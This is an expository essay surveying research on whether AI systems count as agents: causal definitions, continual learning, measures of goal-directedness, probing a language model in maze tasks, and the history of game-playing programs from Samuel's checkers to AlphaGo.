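Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion about frozen systems. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A test based only on how well a goal explains the rock's actual behaviour might wrongly count it as an agent.

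Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

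$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it tries to go left, the probability is

$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$$

so it should go right. Now suppose that an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times out of ten. The two numbers change places, and a mouse that finds out about the change will start going left. Much icier ground would have the same effect. If the mouse slipped three times out of four, its best way of reaching the right-hand square would be to aim for the left.

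Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record which way the mouse tries to go in a single round, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Mechanism variables are the settings behind all the rounds, which are the mouse's rule for choosing, how slippery the ice is, and how often the cheese is on each side. Putting the mouse in the left-hand square once, after it has finished learning, changes an object-level variable but not the mouse's rule. Moving the cheese for every round changes a mechanism variable and gives the mouse time to respond. The sign of an agent is that its rule for choosing responds to changes in the other mechanisms.

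Further experiments can separate what the agent wants from its means of getting it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position is only a means. Its interest in the cheese does not depend on any later effect in this way, so the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure and prove that, under demanding assumptions, it correctly identifies every decision and what the decision is for. Agents must always choose the best available rule, and the experimenter must be able to set every mechanism at will and in a way that agents can find out about. The proof is therefore more useful for clarifying what "agent" means than for testing a robot in a laboratory.

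### The thermostat and its maker

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat connected, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room gets cold, and it will keep doing so for years. By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. If someone swapped left and right on the joystick, a frozen DQN would steer the wrong way in every game, but training it afresh with the swapped joystick would produce a policy that steered correctly. So the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not.

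The table below shows the results of applying both accounts to the same systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, the frozen policy and the bandit program, and the rest of the last two columns follows from the same reasoning.

| System | Did it learn from the consequences of its outputs? (Butlin's test) | Would it adapt by itself? | Would it adapt together with the process that made it? |
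|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Trained image classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen game-player trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact copy made by supervised learning | No | No | Yes |
| Bandit program that is still learning | Not in the required sense | Yes | Yes |

The image classifier passes the test in the last column because, if the people training it decided to call pandas "badgers", training would produce a classifier that answered "badger". The bandit program passes the last two tests because it changes its choices when the payouts change, even though its choices never affect what it faces next.

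Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted a warm room because an engineer wanted thermostats that keep rooms warm, so there is no need to look for a wish inside the device. By the same reasoning, a frozen policy is unlikely to adjust when conditions change, but training again with a different reward will probably produce a policy that pursues the new reward, perhaps in ways that nobody intended.

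The last column is nearly useless for telling agents from other things, though, because almost anything made for a purpose gets a "yes". An appendix to the same paper applies the procedure to a thermometer, its blueprint, and whether its readings are correct. When all three are in the model, the procedure identifies the blueprint as the decision. When a modeller leaves out the blueprint, it identifies the thermometer itself as a decision aimed at correct readings. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since someone did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but then the agent is the person who decided. The same is true of the thermostat, and a system that includes a human engineer unsurprisingly counts as an agent. The result is more interesting for reinforcement learning, where much of the adapting process is itself a program.

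The middle column has a different problem. A frozen DQN still tracks the ball and moves the paddle to meet it, even if someone interferes with the ball's path. It fails the test only because it can't cope when the effects of its own moves change. That is a serious limitation, but it seems odd to conclude that a bandit program choosing between two slot machines is pursuing something, while a system that can recover from so many disturbances is not.

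### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

The conclusion about frozen policies has an important exception, because a frozen policy can still have a memory. This may be why Kenton and colleagues add "in general". Imagine two mechanical mice on the ice that can both see, at the end of each round, where the cheese was. The first always goes right. The second always heads for the side where the cheese was last time. Neither rule changes. While the cheese is usually on the right, the first mouse gets it in 70% of rounds. The second heads right in nine rounds out of ten and succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 66\%$. When the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the first mouse's success rate falls to 30%, while the second mouse's is back at 66% from the second round after the change.

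So the second mouse adapts when its actions start to have different results, although nobody has retrained or redesigned it. It doesn't always make the best choice, but it meets the informal definition of an agent. To adapt this way, a system needs information about the change to reach the part of it that chooses, and changing its weights is only one way to do that.

A language model in an agent loop is like the second mouse in this respect. Suppose the command for running the tests has a new name. The model requests the old one, receives an error message, and requests the new one. It learns this from the text it receives, without any change to its weights. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that language models can learn some things from the prompt. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures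 that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, and by learning from others. Language models probably belong in the last and highest group. The paper also suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to each kind of change. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

It is more useful to describe how fast these systems learn and how long the learning lasts than to ask whether they learn. The coding agent learns the command's new name in one step, much faster than any retraining, but the lesson lasts only as long as the text does. Unless the loop program saves a note, the agent will make the same mistake in its next session. People with severe amnesia may similarly forget a conversation within minutes, but if one of them is making tea and finds the cup broken, they will look for another. Nobody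 would say that such a person has stopped acting, so forming lasting new memories can't be necessary for agency.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting before we can say whether a system is adaptive. In the paper's example, even the simplest policy adapts all the time if giving different outputs for different inputs counts, but it never adapts if it has to give a different output when the same input returns.

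### Learning that never settles

Many reinforcement learning researchers want systems that keep learning for as long as they run. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that the field treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the learner can stop. They would rather treat it as endless adaptation. They trace the field's view to the problems that researchers choose. For example, a program that masters Go has nothing further to learn, because the rules never change. They also complain that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

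*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) offers a precise account of what it means never to stop learning. It defines an agent very broadly, as any function from everything that has happened so far to probabilities for the next action. Given a chosen set of basic behaviours, called a basis, a learner can be described as something that switches between members of the basis in response to experience. For a neural network, the basis might contain one behaviour for every possible setting of the weights. As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restates the idea, a learner stops learning if it eventually adopts one of these behaviours permanently. A continual learner never does. A problem calls for continual learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

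Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated world that has ten versions, each with its own walls, rewards and best policy. At every step the world has a 0.001 probability of switching to another version, so a version lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The learner sees where it is but not which version it is in. The researchers compared two Q-learners over 250 runs. One always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped. The learner that kept adjusting earned more reward. The researchers call this unsurprising, but it is useful because both learners used the same method and only the one that kept adjusting could recover when the world changed.

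Whether a system counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of basis. If the basis for the second mechanical mouse contains only "always go right" and "always go left", the mouse switches between them for ever, since the cheese keeps turning up on both sides, and so it is a continual learner. If the basis also contains "go where the cheese was last time", the mouse settled on that behaviour before the first round and has never learned anything. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights has settled if the basis is all the possible settings of its weights, but it may keep switching as the conversation grows if the basis is a set of fixed reactions to the latest message.

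Abel and colleagues prove that for every agent there are infinitely many bases that describe it as switching in this way, and they ask whether this makes their definition empty. They think it doesn't, because any definition of continual learning will probably need some arbitrary point of comparison, and because in practice engineers don't choose the basis freely. Engineers decide on a network of a certain size and a method for adjusting its weights, and can then ask whether that method ever settles on fixed weights. This is a fair answer for someone building a learner. It is less help to someone who wants to know whether a finished system is an agent, because the answer then depends on what the designer chose to call a weight and what to call a memory. Abel and colleagues also prove that, even once the basis is fixed, the question of whether an agent ever settles is undecidable, meaning that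 no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that *Three Dogmas* calls for adaptation without defining it. They propose a definition from evolution that has two halves. The first is optimising for a known objective. The second is an open-ended search for novelty, in which anything that meets a minimum standard of viability can survive, even if it is not the best solution. By this definition, even the Q-learner that kept adjusting in the ten-version world does only the first half, because it never invents a new objective. The definition may well describe life on Earth better than reward does, but it would be far too strict as a requirement for being an agent. A person who spends an afternoon trying to win one game of chess is acting as an agent the whole time, without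 inventing a new objective.

How much a system loses when it stops learning depends largely on where it works. A Go program can stop learning permanently and play just as well ten years later. A household robot will meet kitchens that its developers never saw and owners who rearrange them, which is a good reason to build robots that learn in use. Google DeepMind has let SIMA 2, a system that acts in virtual worlds, train on its own attempts. A robot that had stopped learning could still look for a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen and try another cupboard when the first was empty. But if its gripper wore down and began to drop things, and it had no memory of earlier attempts, it would keep dropping them until someone trained it again.

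## How can one test whether a system is pursuing a goal?

A robot that looks for a cup in one cupboard, finds it empty and opens the next seems to want a cup. But a robot with the fixed rule "open the cupboards from left to right until a cup appears" would do the same, so we can't tell whether either robot wants a cup just by looking at it. Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat anything as if it had beliefs and desires and chose sensibly in light of them, and that we have good reason to do so whenever this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. When we take the physical stance, we instead predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

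Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

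Under this stance, whether a system has a goal does not depend on how it came to behave as it does. A frozen policy can therefore have a goal, and so can an exact copy of a game-player, even though Butlin refused to call such a copy an agent.

### Device or agent?

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An experimenter steers a yellow triangle up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation compares how well two kinds of description predict the triangle's path.

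A device description mentions only the triangle's last move and what is now in front of it. There are four possible last moves and six things that can be in front (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons), which makes 24 situations. A device is a rule that gives a move for each situation, perhaps with occasional slips. The calculation averages over all such rules, which amounts to learning the rule as the path unfolds. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, each move gets a probability of 1/4. If it goes up every time it is in that situation, the probability of "up" rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

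Under an agent description, the triangle wants one of the four balloons. For each balloon, we find the best moves from every square and assume that the triangle makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. We average over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, so we don't assume that the triangle is good at reaching balloons. We then average over the four balloons.

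Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device descriptions give to the whole path, and $M_g$ the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

The probability of any one long path is tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report its negative natural logarithm, $-\ln M$. Lower numbers are better, and each decrease of 1 means the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

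| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path has a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent descriptions and about 1 in 77 million under the device descriptions, so the odds are roughly 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon favours an agent even more strongly, although the triangle wasted 30 steps, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. A rule about turning predicts the wall-follower's path so well that there is no need to say it wants to avoid walls.

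The random path shows a limit of the method. The calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but rolling a four-sided die predicts 100 random moves better than either description, with a score of $100 \ln 4 = 138.6$. The scores are more informative here than the odds, because the calculation compares only two descriptions and favors one even when neither captures any pattern.

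People often change their goals partway, and the calculation can allow for this. In one path, the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the triangle has only one goal, much of this path is a mistake, whichever balloon that goal is. The agent descriptions therefore score 92.14, much worse than the device descriptions, which score 64.49. Orseau and colleagues then let the assumed goal change with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The agent score for the same path falls to 30.30, which is better than the device score. Switches have to be improbable, because if the triangle could freely change its goal at every step, any path would count as goal-directed.

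This comparison can handle the rock that happens to block a pipe, an example that worried Kenton and colleagues. "It stays where it is" predicts the rock perfectly, and adding a wish to stop the water doesn't improve the prediction. It is harder to decide how much the device descriptions may contain. Orseau and colleagues sketch an ideal version of the test in which a device can be any computer program, and longer programs get less weight. But a planner with a goal is also a program, so anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by including the planner's code. The penalty for the added length stays the same however long the system goes on behaving like an agent. They therefore consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. Since agents would not be penalized for the time they spend planning, nearly everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier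 penalty on complicated goals to compensate. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on the penalty chosen for planning.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the device descriptions and ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. They represent a goal by a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each outcome. For every level of average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while behaving as randomly as possible in every other respect. Together these policies form a set, $\Pi_U$, that covers everything from very bad to perfect pursuit of the goal. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy $\pi$ (entropy is a measure of randomness) is then

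$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is each decision in turn, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the system has observed when it makes that decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the best-fitting model of a system pursuing the goal predicts what the system does, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it.

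Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and heads towards it 80% of the time. Let getting the cheese be worth +1 and not getting it −1.

1. For a single decision like this one, every policy in $\Pi_U$ heads for the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the payoffs influence the choice.
2. The best prediction of this mouse is 0.8, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$. The expected utility is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy 0.8, which is its probability of getting the cheese.)
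3. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$.
4. For random guessing it is $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$.
5. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is therefore $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because missing the cheese every time is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could add a minus sign in such cases. Changing the payoffs to +2 and −2 makes no difference, because half the $\beta$ then gives the same predictions. If $\beta$ were fixed, larger payoffs would give a mouse that always went to the cheese a higher score, even though its behavior was the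 same.

The score adds up over decisions, so 100 moves, each a choice among four directions, could give a total of up to 138.6 nats. This total measures how much evidence there is that a system has a goal, not how strongly the system is motivated.

The rock in the pipe scores 0 because it has only one option, so there is nothing to predict. The thermostat gets the highest possible score because it has two options and always takes the one that brings the room nearer the right temperature. Orseau and colleagues considered it a borderline case because a simple rule predicts its behavior just as well as assuming a goal does, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not include a comparison with such a rule.

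Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, try to show that the measure fails in stranger cases. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so searching for cheese looks just like wandering. The measure gives every possible mouse a 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest score, which makes all mice equally goal-directed. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. The score is again 0 if only the ending matters, but it may not be 0 if the modeller treats the two routes as different outcomes. Neither case seems very damaging to a measure of evidence. A maze without cheese gives an observer no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no goal.

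### Goals that nobody listed

Both calculations need someone to suggest the goals. Orseau and colleagues' candidate goals were the four balloons, so a triangle whose goal was an empty corner would look like a device or a very clumsy agent. MacDermott and colleagues partly solve this problem. An investigator who suspects that a recommendation system is trying to influence its users' preferences, but doesn't know in which direction, can name the preferences as the target. An algorithm then searches for the utility function over those preferences that best predicts the system's choices.

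The researchers tried this search in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to cross to the far corner. A cliff runs along the top edge, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent's score fell towards 0 as the researchers made more of its moves random, as a measure of this kind should. They then made the task easier by extending the target area from one square to as many as four. An agent that played perfectly now scored lower for its actual goal, because more policies would have done well at the task. But the search for an unknown goal still found a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than a goal of reaching any of the four.

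So the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the reward specified. This is a small example of what Rajcic and Søgaard call the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese or to stop another mouse from eating it. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments, such as swapping the cheese for a different kind, can rule out some alternatives, but one can always add another detail to the supposed goal.

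Any system can be said to have a goal if the goal can be specified in unlimited detail. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and it would succeed. For the same reason, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. They avoid the problem by choosing targets outside the system's own actions, and mention that one could penalise complicated goals instead. Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as a reasonable goal before the calculation starts. Abel and colleagues think this makes the result depend on the observer.

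It is also hard to tell ends from means with this measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. This helps investigators, because a system with plans for next week will already show signs of a goal tomorrow. But it also means that a traveller who has to cross a bridge to get home will appear at least as goal-directed towards crossing the bridge as towards getting home. Investigators could separate the two by changing what leads to what, as Kenton and colleagues do.

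### When different goals produce the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. As long as cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, its movements can't distinguish it from a mouse that is looking for cheese. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to add something else yellow, such as a lemon. A good score in familiar conditions is compatible with several goals, which is one reason a trained program's goal can differ from the one its developers intended.

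Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this limit mathematically. They assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on what anyone can predict from its past behaviour alone about how it will act in an environment where nobody has watched it. An observer who knew that the mouse wanted cheese would still not know what it expected to find behind a door it had never tried.

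Maximum entropy goal-directedness depends heavily on the situations in which the system is observed. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different parts of the environment. Their method also requires the investigator to run other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough.

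The usual advice is to disturb the system and see whether it still achieves its apparent goal, but the kind of disturbance matters. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a comparison between controllers that had learned to make simulated robots walk and a very simple oscillator, which moves the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignores the sensors. The oscillator performed competitively on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator was unaffected. The oscillator cannot detect whether it is walking, so this test alone could wrongly suggest that it pursues walking more persistently than the learned controllers do. An obstacle that required a change of gait would be a better test.

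Inferring a system's goal is even harder when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, both the other mouse and an observer have to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The observer therefore has to consider what each mouse thinks the other is thinking. The methods Rajcic and Søgaard review for calculating this become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

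### Unable, or not trying?

The essay *Goal-directedness* describes a problem for any test based on explanation. How far a system pursues a goal should be mostly independent of how competent it is, yet a goal is a poor predictor of what an incompetent system will do. A beginner at chess wants to win, but we would predict their moves badly if we assumed they chose winning ones. This problem is common in practice. Lassiter and Bent, for example, define goal-directed behaviour as an *ability* to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that definition, an expert who cares little about winning would wrongly count as more goal-directed than a beginner who is trying hard to win.

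Orseau and colleagues allow for incompetence by supposing that an agent makes mistakes at random, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) also models how the agent plans. In its model, the agent forms a plan based on its goal and present situation, acts on the plan, and updates it as the situation changes. An observer who knows that someone plans only a few steps ahead can recognise a walk into a dead end as an attempt to reach the exit.

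A more direct approach is to measure the ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

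where $R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random choices, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 therefore means that the model did as well as it could, which may still be badly.

The tasks involve stacking virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To gauge the model's ability, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17.4 cm, and the model's own 16.6 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then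 $(16.6 - 15)/(17.4 - 15) = 0.67$.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 for goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. High ability also did not guarantee high goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to decide which towers to build.

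The length of the larger tasks doesn't fully explain this, although language models often do worse when they have more text to deal with. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models usually did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves. Encouragement had some effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which built higher towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and lower ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it didn't reach its full ability.

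The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of a model. These models are now several generations old, so the ranking matters less now than the method. The method's main weakness is that it assumes models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able than it is, and could score 1. Everitt and colleagues also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to answer briefly may stop measuring to keep its answer short, in which case its low score reflects a conflict between goals and is weak evidence of how goal-directed the model is overall.

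### Looking inside

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than chance would. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan uses this example to show why we might care about a system's internal workings as well as its results, and regards agency as a mechanical fact about those workings. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) makes a stronger claim, arguing that the apparent purpose of its simulated creatures comes from the observer, and that a system has goals of its own only if its parts form an integrated whole of causes and effects. A less demanding test is to look for an internal representation of the goal, the surroundings and a route between them.

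In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with tests of behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, mazes drawn in text and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the drawing.

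In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the useless key in 67.3% of runs. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had a second goal, misunderstood the maze, or was following a habit.

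Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network. They then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to work out from the activations what each square of the maze contained. In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, the probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of squares. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, got 39.1% right. The recovered map showed walls poorly and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. But even in the largest mazes, the square marked as most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one.

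With such a map, an investigator can test whether a wrong move would have been right in the maze as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes passed this test. These would then be sensible attempts to reach the goal by an agent with a bad map, which comparing the moves with the real maze could not have shown. However, in a fairly open maze about two of the four moves lead towards any given goal, so about half of the mistakes would pass the test even with an unrelated map. Among mazes where the model made mistakes, the evidence is strongest in those with the fewest walls, where the recovered map accounted for 88.4% of the mistakes, compared with only 37.4% in the densest mazes.

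Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. The best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in words and 66.5% afterward. Longer plans were harder to detect. Before the reasoning, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the recovered maze map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterward. Arghal and colleagues think the model's attention may shift from the general layout to the next step.

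Reading a map of the maze from the model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers together, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. The evidence linking the map to the model's behaviour is therefore still mostly correlational.

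Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such a search can work in general, because different systems may represent the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then tested whether a probe could identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is an obstacle to a universal goal detector, but it doesn't rule out a probe made for one particular model, like the one Arghal and colleagues built. There may also be no explicit representation of a goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

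The probes also do not explain the useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association. Their map probe classified each square as a wall, an open square, the agent, the goal or padding around the smaller mazes. It had no category for keys, so the maps could not show whether the model represented the key as something to reach.

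## Are programs that play board and video games agents?

Every test for goals requires someone to propose a goal, which can be difficult when a system is working in a kitchen or holding a conversation. Board games and most video games provide one because their rules determine the winner or the score. Programmers have also spent nearly 70 years writing programs that play a few of these games by very different methods, so we can see what search, learning and human examples each contribute.

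### From checkers to Atari

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that usually looks at least three moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. The score is a weighted sum of features of the position, and the program uses 16 features at a time from Samuel's list of 38.

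The program learned the weights by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha's score for a position differed from the score the search found a move later, Alpha changed its weights to bring the two closer together, much as Q-learning does. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha kept losing, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically. After 28 games, it was playing like "a better-than-average player". Samuel concluded that 8 or 10 hours of machine time could be enough for a program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

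Samuel's checkers program learned how to play, but Samuel set its goal himself by fixing the sign of one term, the difference in pieces between the two sides. The program could not change this sign, which Samuel regarded as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the same program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

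Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, relied much more on search. It evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success to its special chips, parallel search, complex evaluation function and database of grandmaster games. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, reports that the team of engineers altered the machine's weights for positional features between games. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, then, this adapting was the work of the team and the machine together.

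DQN, the Atari player from 2015, had no list of features and no rules to search with. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which replicated the system, notes that DQN used the same network design and settings for all the games and beat human players at most of them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an earlier version that already learned directly from screen images. It stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them. The designers still decided that a higher score was better, but they no longer had to decide what a good position looks like, because DQN learned the aim of each game from the score alone.

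### Learning Go from people, and then without them

For years, neither approach worked well for Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which first learned to imitate experts. A network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server correctly predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

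The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11%. This illustrates how imitating a player differs from trying to win, since an imitator gets no credit for a winning move that the expert missed. But inside AlphaGo's search, the original network, trained by imitation, worked better than the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

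A third network learned to predict a game's winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. Using these networks and a search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

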